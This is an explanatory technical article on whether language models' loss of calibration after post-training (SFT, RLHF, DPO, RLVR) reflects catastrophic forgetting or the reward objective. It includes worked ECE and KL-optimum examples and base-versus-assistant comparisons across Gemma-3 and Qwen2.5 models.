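# Is the loss of calibration in post-training a form of catastrophic forgetting?

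## Calibration, post-training and catastrophic forgetting

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and these probabilities can serve as a measure of its confidence in an answer. The model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Large models tend to be fairly well calibrated after pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which they learn to predict text. Post-training, which then turns them into assistants, often leaves them overconfident. One explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it had learned because it is then trained on something else. A rival explanation is that the new training objective causes the overconfidence, since it may reward excess confidence or fail to penalise it.

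### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and it is separate from accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the example of a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

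The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and we sort the answers into two bins, split at 70% confidence. The model gives six answers with 60% confidence and gets three right, so accuracy in the lower bin is 50% and the gap is 0.10. It gives the other four with 90% confidence and gets three right, so accuracy in the upper bin is 75% and the gap is 0.15. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. The model is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in both bins.

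Ranking is a separate property. It concerns whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the confidence scale. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The ten answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs and ties in 12, so the AUROC is (9 + 6) ÷ 24, or 0.625.

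Now keep the ten answers and change only the confidence:

| Confidence on the six answers / on the four | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 90% | 60% | 0.12 | 0.625 | 0.240 |
| 50% / 75% | 60% | 0 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| 60% / 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.240 |

In the second row, rescaling repairs the calibration and leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The third row also has an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores no longer contain any information about which answers are doubtful. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), captures this difference. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a loss that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. If post-training only stretches the scale of confidence, as in the step from the second row to the first, one could argue that the model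 has lost very little, but that is harder to argue if AUROC falls.

### Three readings of confidence

A language model contains no single number that is its confidence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the ways of obtaining one into three groups. The first is token probability, where a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which the model processes text. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probability of an answer's letter, such as B. For a longer answer, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens, usually with a correction for length. The second is agreement among samples, where researchers ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. This works even when a company hides the probabilities. The third is stated confidence, where researchers ask the model to write a number for its confidence.

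These readings can differ greatly for the same model on the same questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question. Llama-3.2-3B, a post-trained model from Meta, got 23% right. Its ECE was a respectable 0.085 by token probability but 0.625 by stated confidence. All five of their main models looked worse by stated confidence on that exam, though on easier tests the difference was mostly small and sometimes reversed.

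"Token probability" can mean either the raw probability of the chosen letter or that probability as a share of the total for all valid letters. Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, switching between the two changed the ECE by 0.149 on average, and in one case from 0.891 to 0.066. A base model, which has only been pretrained, has not been trained to reply with only a letter and may well spread probability over other continuations, so the choice of measure could bias a comparison of calibration before and after post-training.

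In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) isolated the effect of the prompt. They kept each answer and its correctness label fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. Average confidence rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE. The shift was weaker in base models, which makes it harder to compare base and post-trained models under one prompt. A claim that post-training damages calibration therefore means little unless we know which confidence measure and prompt were used.

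### From base model to assistant

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers pretrain a network by exposing it to billions or trillions of examples. The network's weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections, change to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) formally defines the objective as maximising the sum of log P(next token | preceding tokens) over the training text. This is equivalent to minimising the negative of that sum, a loss called cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

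Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the next step. Developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses, using the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. Only the data differ, so a new objective can't explain any calibration lost during SFT.

Preference training aims at answers that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human comparisons of answers, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to produce answers with high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model (*Beyond Static Models*, 2026). It uses pairs of answers to the same question and, as *WildTrace* (2026) formulates it, raises the likelihood of the preferred answer over the other, relative to a reference model. In both methods, an answer can win a comparison without being any more likely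 to be true.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The model generates answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. In the basic scheme, a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 55% or 99%.

The order of these stages varies. Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from a Swiss public consortium, started from the earlier Apertus models and went through further pretraining, SFT, RLVR and then DPO, with one more alignment step for the smaller model. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the sequence in *Apertus 1.5* and release checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the successive stages, so outsiders can measure calibration at each stage and see where it deteriorates.

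Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OLMo 3, and found calibration results in none of them. However, OpenAI had earlier documented the effect of RLHF on GPT-4's calibration.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting was observed long before language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it had learned them thoroughly. Then they trained it on 17 sums involving the number two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after five more rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget when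 they learn similar material, but gradually, which is why the network's forgetting was called "catastrophic".

French attributes the forgetting to the same feature that makes such networks useful, which is that one set of weights stores everything. Changing the weights to fit the new sums also changes the responses to the old sums. The second round of training did not reward wrong answers to the old sums, so those errors were a side effect. Whether "forgetting" explains anything about the loss of calibration depends on whether that loss is also a side effect.

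A network that can no longer recall something may still store it. Early researchers measured "savings", the speed with which a network relearns what it seems to have lost, and often found that it relearned very quickly, though later work also found deeper losses. Language models show a similar mixture. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a model on facts about invented people and then fine-tuned it on new people only. Recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly declined. They traced the collapse to a shift of all the old representations in a common direction, which made the facts inaccessible but left them largely intact. When they removed a single direction from each weight update in a pretrained language model, old facts became retrievable again.

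Ordinary post-training seems to do fairly mild damage to a model's knowledge. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared answers to the same questions before and after post-training, across almost 30 combinations of model and training method. They counted the answers that went from right to wrong and subtracted the number expected from guessing. Forgetting was low to moderate overall after instruction tuning and after reasoning training that started with a base model, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. But this method cannot detect a change in confidence, because an answer that is right both times counts as retained even if its probability has gone from 70% to 99%. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, found that a model's uncertainty can become less reliable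 well before its accuracy falls.

A broader definition would include such changes. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as any change in a model's outputs on earlier data. Probabilities are outputs, so by that definition a model that becomes overconfident on old material has forgotten something, whatever caused the overconfidence. The definition is sensible for someone who wants to prevent change, but it is too broad for a question about causes because it also covers changes that the new objective rewards.

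Researchers have four main families of remedy:

- Weight constraints penalise movement away from the earlier weights; in the variant called weight consolidation, the penalty is heaviest for the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks.
- Replay mixes earlier training data, or text that the model itself generates as a substitute, into the new training.
- KL penalties act on the outputs, adding a cost that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the model in training and a fixed earlier copy.
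- Model merging comes after training and averages the weights of the new model with those of the old one, an approach that *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists among the ways to retain general knowledge.

Some of these methods work very well against ordinary forgetting. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a small post-trained Llama model to write code in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and its scores on general-knowledge tests fell. A KL penalty on replayed text, including text that the model had generated itself, almost eliminated the fall. However, a small model that had already trained close to its capacity could not learn new material without losing old material. Merging has a weaker record, and Harmon and colleagues found that it did not reliably reduce forgetting.

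### What turns on the answer

If post-training erases calibration the way new training erased the sums McCloskey and Cohen's network had learned, these remedies should prevent the loss with little harm to performance on the new task, since success at that task does not depend on overconfidence. If the objective itself drives confidence up, they can only slow the change. The penalty and the reward then push the same probabilities in opposite directions, and training ends in a compromise set by the strength of the penalty. In that case, a developer would do better to change the objective or correct the model's confidence after training.

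The test's results can be hard to interpret. A strong enough KL penalty preserves any property of the earlier model, including calibration, because it keeps the model from changing much. Preserved calibration is therefore weak evidence that the original loss was forgetting, unless the model also learned the new task about as well as it would have without the penalty. A failure to preserve calibration is also ambiguous, at least for merging, because merging sometimes fails to prevent ordinary forgetting.

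Researchers have argued for both explanations. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence of fine-tuned models to catastrophic forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) includes calibration among the things that fine-tuning should preserve. It reports that standard SFT worsened the Brier score of stated confidence by 14.7 points in one setting. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports the other explanation. Its theory predicts calibration for models trained with cross-entropy, including those trained by SFT, but gives no reason to expect it after RLHF, DPO or RLVR.

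Whether the loss of calibration is a form of forgetting may depend on the stage of post-training. SFT keeps the loss function of pretraining but changes the data, so forgetting is a plausible explanation there. Preference training and RLVR change both the data and the objective, so measuring calibration before and after training can't separate the effects of the two changes.

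## What theory says about forgetting, training objectives and confidence

Theory can predict the separate effects on confidence of changing the data and changing the objective. This first requires a definition of forgetting that includes changes in confidence without counting every change as forgetting.

### What counts as forgetting

Most research on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, measures forgetting as a drop in accuracy on earlier tasks. Item-level measures, such as Harmon and colleagues' count of answers that went from right to wrong, reveal losses that average accuracy would hide when other answers improve. Neither kind of measure includes the model's confidence in its answers.

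Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, object that accuracy misses some changes, because a model's outputs can change while its score stays the same. Comparing outputs directly, for instance through the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning, detects these changes. But like Marek and colleagues' definition, this method also counts justified changes, such as added confidence in something the model has learned, as forgetting.

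Sanati and colleagues' own definition of forgetting is meant to exclude justified changes of that kind. In their test, the learner generates data from its own predictions and then trains on that data with its usual update rule. The test compares the learner's average predictions after this training with its predictions before. The generated data contain no new information, so if the predictions have shifted on average, the update has destroyed some of what the learner had learned. The size of the shift is the learner's "propensity to forget".

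Suppose, for example, that a learner has seen seven heads in ten coin tosses and predicts heads with probability 0.7. It generates one more toss from that prediction and updates on it. With probability 0.7 the toss is heads and the new prediction is 8/11; with probability 0.3 it is tails and the new prediction is 7/11. The average new prediction is 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7, which matches the original, so the learner passes the consistency test. This learner is a simple Bayesian, and Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating always passes. Networks trained by gradient descent failed the test in all their experiments, even when the data distribution never changed, and learning was most efficient with a moderate amount of forgetting.

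Confidence is part of a learner's predictions, so this definition can cover the loss of calibration, but it does not distinguish between causes. A learner would also fail the test if its training objective made it more confident on its own generated tosses, so the same event would count as both forgetting and an effect of the objective. The measure also requires access to the update rule, so nobody can compute it from two released models. French's account of the arithmetic network uses a narrower sense of forgetting that is more useful for a question about causes, namely a loss that the new training did not reward. ECE on old questions can reveal such a loss of calibration, provided that other evidence rules out the objective as the cause.

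### Why pretraining calibrates

Take a group of questions with two possible answers each. The model gives its leading answer probability p, and that answer is right in a share a of the cases. The average cross-entropy is

L(p) = −a log p − (1 − a) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when confidence p equals accuracy a, because its slope is zero where a/p = (1 − a)/(1 − p) and it rises on both sides of that point. If the model is 70% confident on a group of questions and gets 60% of them right, the loss is 0.696. Lowering confidence to 60% reduces it to 0.673. The model can make this small reduction on every such group without learning anything new about the answers.

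This shows that calibrated probabilities are optimal, but not that training finds them. A language model outputs probabilities for tokens, and the same answer can be worded in many ways ("Paris", "It's Paris"), so its confidence in an answer is spread over many strings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* addresses this with an argument from "local loss optimality", which means that no adjustment from a given set would reduce the model's loss on test data. The relevant adjustments are rules such as "whenever confidence in the leading answer is 70%, reduce the probability of every wording of that answer".

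Only one of the argument's three steps has a full proof. The theory proves that, for any way of grouping wordings into answers, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule of this kind would reduce its loss. A model is also close to calibrated if and only if it is close to locally loss-optimal.

The next step is to assume that pretraining has already made every reduction in loss that is easy to learn. Earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues partly supports this assumption. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks yields a model that those adjustments cannot improve. Nobody has proved that pretraining a real language model achieves this.

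The remaining step concerns which adjustments are easy. To make "Paris" answers less likely, a model must change its probabilities from the first token, before it has written any answer. It therefore needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up with each answer. Given such estimates, a small additional circuit could provably carry out the adjustment. The proof covers only what a network can represent, not whether training would learn the circuit. The argument as a whole is therefore a conjecture with one rigorous step, though the measured calibration of base models mostly agrees with it.

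For post-training, the most important condition is that the model be loss-optimal on the questions used to test it. SFT on medical dialogues, for example, still uses a proper loss but no longer applies it to trivia. If the weight changes distort the model's confidence on trivia, no term in the loss corrects it. Forgetting could damage calibration in this way even under an objective that never favours overconfidence.

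SFT can also make a model overconfident without any forgetting. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026), maximising the likelihood of example answers is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. But developers have only a finite sample of that distribution, and repeated passes over a small sample can push the probability of each training answer towards 1. The model then overfits and becomes overconfident on new questions of the same type. A proper loss protects calibration only to the extent that the training sample represents later questions.

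A model that works through a long calculation usually cannot predict its final answer at the outset, so the theory does not predict that it will be calibrated in such cases, even if it is a base model. Comparing a base model that answers immediately with an assistant that reasons first therefore varies both post-training and reasoning.

### The optimum of reward training

RLHF, and RLVR in its standard form, maximise an average reward minus a penalty for moving away from an earlier model:

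average reward − β × KL(model ‖ base)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the earlier model is often the result of SFT, but here it is simplest to take it as the base model. The optimum has an exact formula, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Write q(y) for the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, and r(y) for the reward. Define a target distribution

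target(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking the logarithm of q(y)/target(y) and averaging over q gives

KL(q ‖ target) = log Z − (average reward − β × KL(q ‖ base)) ÷ β

The bracketed term is the training objective. Since log Z does not depend on q, maximising the objective minimises the KL divergence from the trained model to the target. That divergence is zero only when the two are equal, so the optimal model's probabilities are the base model's probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

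*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls the second factor a "pseudo-likelihood". A real likelihood measures how probable the observed evidence is under each hypothesis, whereas here the developer chooses β, and a smaller β treats the same reward as stronger evidence. The proof that exact Bayesian learners do not forget therefore does not guarantee that a model trained this way will be calibrated.

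### An example with indistinguishable questions

The formula does not produce overconfidence when it is applied to each question separately. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Such a model is always right, so full confidence would be justified. With a stronger penalty (a larger β), the optimum would be underconfident. For example, if the base model gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 0.70, the optimum at β = 1 raises it only to 0.86.

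A real model cannot reach this optimum on new questions, because it would have to know all the answers. Suppose instead that it faces many questions it cannot tell apart. Each has two possible answers, the base model gives the leading one 0.70, and the leading one is right 70% of the time. The model must use one probability p for all of them. Averaged over the questions, the leading answer earns a reward of 0.7 and the other earns 0.3. The formula becomes

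p ÷ (1 − p) = (0.70 ÷ 0.30) × exp((0.7 − 0.3) ÷ β)

| Penalty | Confidence in the leading answer | Accuracy of the leading answer | Share of sampled answers that are right | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 0.70 | 70% | 58% | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.78 | 70% | 61% | 0.015 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.945 | 70% | 68% | 0.19 |
| No penalty | 1 | 70% | 70% | 0.36 |

The model has learned nothing about which questions are the exceptions, and its leading answer is right as often as before. Its confidence has risen because giving the leading answer more often earns more reward. A model that samples from a calibrated distribution gives the less likely answer 30% of the time and is usually wrong when it does. Training removes these less likely answers by moving their probability to the leading answer, so the probabilities no longer measure how likely an answer is to be right.

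The average reward is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 1. Cross-entropy is a curve with its minimum at p = 0.70. Moving to p = 0.945 raises it from 0.611 to 0.911, which is the kind of avoidable loss that the local-optimality argument assumes pretraining removes. The KL penalty adds a curved term to the reward, which moves the optimum back below p = 1. But it would restore p = 0.70 only if β were infinite, and the reward would then have no effect.

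More generally, if the base model is calibrated with confidence c on such a group, training adds (2c − 1)/β to the log-odds of the leading answer. At β = 0.2, groups with confidences of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 move to 0.80, 0.945 and 0.998. Their order stays the same, so AUROC across the groups does not change, and a suitable rescaling would recover the original values. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) by one fitted number, would come close but would not be exact, because the log-odds have grown by different factors (about 3.5, 3.4 and 2.8). Without a penalty, all three groups end at 1 and can no longer be ranked.

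The example is greatly simplified. Real questions differ, models can partly tell them apart, and reward training also makes models more accurate, which justifies some of the added confidence. The mechanism applies as long as there are some questions the model cannot tell apart.

### Changing the reward instead of adding an anchor

If the objective causes the overconfidence, a different reward should remove it, even without a penalty that ties the model to its earlier version. One such reward uses the Brier score. The model states a confidence c, and its reward is reduced by the squared difference between c and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, the average penalty is 0.7 × (1 − c)² + 0.3 × c², which is lowest at c = 0.70. This reward corrects the stated confidence, but it doesn't necessarily correct the token probabilities of the answer itself.

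Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a change that acts on the answer probabilities directly. They were looking for diversity, but their analysis applies to calibration as well. In ordinary reward training, the model samples its own answers, so an answer with probability 0.7 comes up for reward more often than one with probability 0.3. The average update is

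Σ p(y) × r(y) × ∇ log p(y)

where ∇ denotes the direction of change in the weights. The factor p(y) means that answers which are already common get larger updates. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of the answer, which cancels that factor. For nonnegative rewards, the probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards.

In the example, the average rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, so the model settles at a calibrated confidence of 0.70 without any anchor. This happens because removing the factor p(y) from the reward gradient leaves Σ r(y) × ∇ log p(y), which is the update from cross-entropy training on the right answers, and cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule.

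This exact result assumes a simplified learner with access to its own answer probabilities. The practical version estimates them from how often each answer appears in a small group of samples. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good end points, ordinary training concentrated on one, and the correction reduced the distance to the desired distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Sinha and colleagues did not measure calibration on these grids, so the experiments support the mechanism but don't show whether the correction reduces overconfidence.

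The same example shows why the definition in *Forgetting is Everywhere* cannot settle the question of causes. Suppose the model with 70% confidence generates the correct answers itself, with the leading answer correct 70% of the time, and is then trained on the resulting rewards. Its confidence rises on average, even though it encounters nothing it did not already expect. It has forgotten something by the consistency test, but not by the narrower definition, because the reward favoured the change.

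### Rewards that favour likely text

Human preferences can produce overconfidence in another way. Suppose that the reward contains no information about correctness and simply equals α times the logarithm of the base probability. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

base(y) × exp(α log base(y) ÷ β) = base(y)^(1 + α/β)

up to the rescaling constant. Raising probabilities to a power and rescaling them is what a lower sampling temperature does, with temperature 1 ÷ (1 + α/β). If α equals β, the power is 2 and the temperature is one half. A confidence of 0.70 between two answers becomes 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Accuracy stays the same, and dividing the logits by 2 restores the original confidence exactly.

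Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found evidence that human ratings contain such a term. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses from a preference dataset, where both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The overall helpfulness rating rose with the likelihood of the text under a base model, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. People apparently like familiar text, so even a perfect reward model trained on their ratings would sharpen the distribution. The estimates show that α is positive, at least in these data, but they do not convert directly into a temperature for whole answers, because Zhang and colleagues measured likelihood per token and the effect also depends on β.

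Some developers use a model's confidence as the reward so that they can train without known answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) examined methods that reward low uncertainty or agreement with the majority of the model's own samples. Their analysis shows that these methods sharpen the model's initial distribution, and in their experiments performance rose and then fell. Sharpening helps where the initial confidence matches correctness and hurts where it doesn't. The reward depends on the current model, not the fixed base model, so sharpening increases the reward for sharpening further. If the reward is α times the current log-probability and the KL penalty toward the base model has weight β, the optimum raises the base model's probabilities to the power β/(β − α). Once α reaches β, all the probability goes to the most likely answer.

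The equivalence with temperature has a limit that affects attempts to reverse the change. The reward formula works on whole sequences, and Karan and Du (2025) point out in *Reasoning with Sampling* that raising the probability of whole sequences to a power differs from lowering the temperature at each token. In an example adapted from theirs, a model begins with A 44% of the time and always continues in the same way. It begins with B 56% of the time and then splits evenly between two continuations. Squaring the probabilities of the three complete sequences (0.44, 0.28 and 0.28) and rescaling gives A 55%, while squaring and rescaling only the first-token probabilities gives A 38%. On multiple-choice questions with a one-letter answer, the two operations are the same, so temperature scaling should undo the change. For longer answers, the sharpening can change which answer ranks first, and no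 adjustment that keeps the order of the answers can repair that.

### Collapse onto few answers

Researchers have mostly studied the sharpening effect of rewards as a loss of diversity. Korbak and colleagues observed that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In a footnote, they mention that a full distribution lets us measure the model's uncertainty, which we can't do once the distribution collapses. They argue that the penalty prevents this collapse.

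GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute that the usual penalty is enough. Their argument compares two answers at the optimum, where the rescaling constant cancels:

target(y₁) ÷ target(y₂) = (base(y₁) ÷ base(y₂)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) ÷ β)

A linear difference in reward thus becomes an exponential difference in probability. With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a low penalty, a reward advantage of only 0.01 makes one answer about 22,000 times as probable relative to the other as it was in the base model. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, however small β is. A correct answer that the base model rarely gave therefore remains rare relative to one it often gave. Low diversity is then the optimal solution to the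 objective, and a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one does not solve the problem in general.

Unequal rewards create new confidence in one answer over another, as in the example with indistinguishable questions, whereas equal rewards preserve the base model's relative confidence, so any concentration that results was already in the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy raises the reward of good answers that the base model rarely gives, until all good answers are equally probable. This improves diversity but doesn't make the probabilities match how often an answer is right.

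Sinha and colleagues make the stronger claim that collapse is inevitable during training without a penalty, even among equally good answers. In their simplified model, the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where p is an answer's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. If every answer earns the same reward, the probabilities don't change. With two right answers and one wrong one, the more likely right answer becomes even more likely relative to the other, but this slows as the wrong answer disappears, because the average reward approaches the reward of a right answer. A training run of normal length could well stop long before the collapse is complete.

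*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty and a base model that gives every answer some probability, the optimum also gives every answer some probability, so it cannot collapse to a single one. The optimum can still be poorly calibrated. At β = 0.2 in the example, both answers have positive probability, but confidence exceeds accuracy by 24.5 percentage points.

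All these results describe an optimum that a model may be unable to represent. Dymetman considers this the normal case and illustrates it with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and spreads its probability over the correct outputs almost as the base model does. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. If the optimum is unavailable and these two models are the only choices, the second scores higher when β is below about 0.06, because its five-point advantage in correctness then outweighs the penalty. A developer who lowers β to get more correct answers may therefore get a model that concentrates its probability on few of them instead of keeping the base model's distribution over them.

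The training code may also optimise something other than the stated objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that several common ways of estimating the KL penalty from samples give biased gradients, including the one in the popular algorithm GRPO. One simple estimator has an expected gradient of zero when the code adds it to the loss, so on average it applies no penalty. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* describes, so the balance between reward and penalty varies from question to question. The β that a developer reports is therefore a poor guide to how strongly training kept the model's probabilities close to their earlier values.

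### Rival predictions

The two explanations predict many of the same observations. In the example, the reward alone causes both the model's overconfidence and its distance from the base model, so the two rise together. A correlation between distance and miscalibration across training runs is therefore weak evidence for forgetting. Training that has no incentive to raise confidence is a better test, as is a reward that removes the incentive.

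| Test | Forgetting explanation | Objective explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moving further from the base model | Harm grows with the distance, whatever the training rewards | Harm depends on whether the loss is proper; distance alone does little |
| Training on unrelated material with a proper loss | Calibration on the old questions suffers | Calibration on the old questions mostly survives |
| SFT compared with reinforcement learning | SFT can do as much harm, or more | Reinforcement learning does more harm |
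| Anchors and replay | They restore calibration at little cost to the new task | They restore it only by giving up reward |
| A better reward with no anchor | The damage remains | Calibration returns |

SFT can forget more than reinforcement learning, although its training objective might suggest the opposite. SFT minimises a forward KL divergence, which penalises a model for missing any part of the data, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL divergence, which lets the model concentrate on part of its target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why SFT can still forget more when a model already has many separate kinds of behaviour. SFT takes probability away from old behaviour to cover the new data, whereas reinforcement learning can shift the part of the distribution that it samples from and leave the rest alone. If SFT forgets more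 but damages calibration less, that is evidence against forgetting as a general explanation for the loss of calibration.

Forgetting disturbs the weights, which can make a model miscalibrated but not necessarily overconfident. Overconfidence would result if accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same, whereas a reward for correct answers pushes confidence up even at constant accuracy. Overconfidence without a fall in accuracy therefore fits the training-objective explanation better, although overfitting during SFT can produce the same pattern.

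When developers replay pretraining text with cross-entropy, they bring back a proper loss as well as old data. If calibration recovers, the old examples may have prevented forgetting, or the proper loss may have counteracted the reward. As with a KL penalty, how much performance on the new task falls can help distinguish these explanations.

Both explanations can be true of the same model. SFT might disturb its confidence on old questions, and later reinforcement learning might then sharpen the disturbed probabilities. The two causes can also combine within one stage. For example, a model might learn from rewards in mathematics to commit to its leading answer, and then do the same on history questions. The objective produced this behavior, but nothing in the training rewarded overconfidence about history. The loss of calibration on history questions is a side effect, as in forgetting, but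 a better reward in mathematics could prevent it.

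## Comparisons of released models before and after post-training

Many developers of open models release the base model along with the finished assistant, so outsiders can compare their calibration on the same questions. OpenAI published an early such comparison for GPT-4 in 2023. It used the probabilities of the answer letters on multiple-choice questions as the model's confidence, and found that ECE was higher after post-training. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, note that OpenAI covered a single model and did not analyse how the distribution of confidence had shifted. Studies of open models have since covered multiple models and analysed this shift.

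### Seven pairs on one exam

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measured the calibration of seven pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, before and after post-training, and then tried to restore the lost calibration by merging. The models come from Google's Gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, and the number in each model's name gives its size in billions of weights.

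| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

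ECE rises in every pair, while accuracy changes by at most three percentage points and falls in only four pairs. Lost knowledge therefore explains very little of the increase. If Gemma-3-12B had kept its old confidence and become 2.6 points less accurate, its ECE would have risen by roughly 0.03, but it rose by 0.51. The rest of the increase comes from higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average confidence of the Gemma-3 models rose from around 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy.

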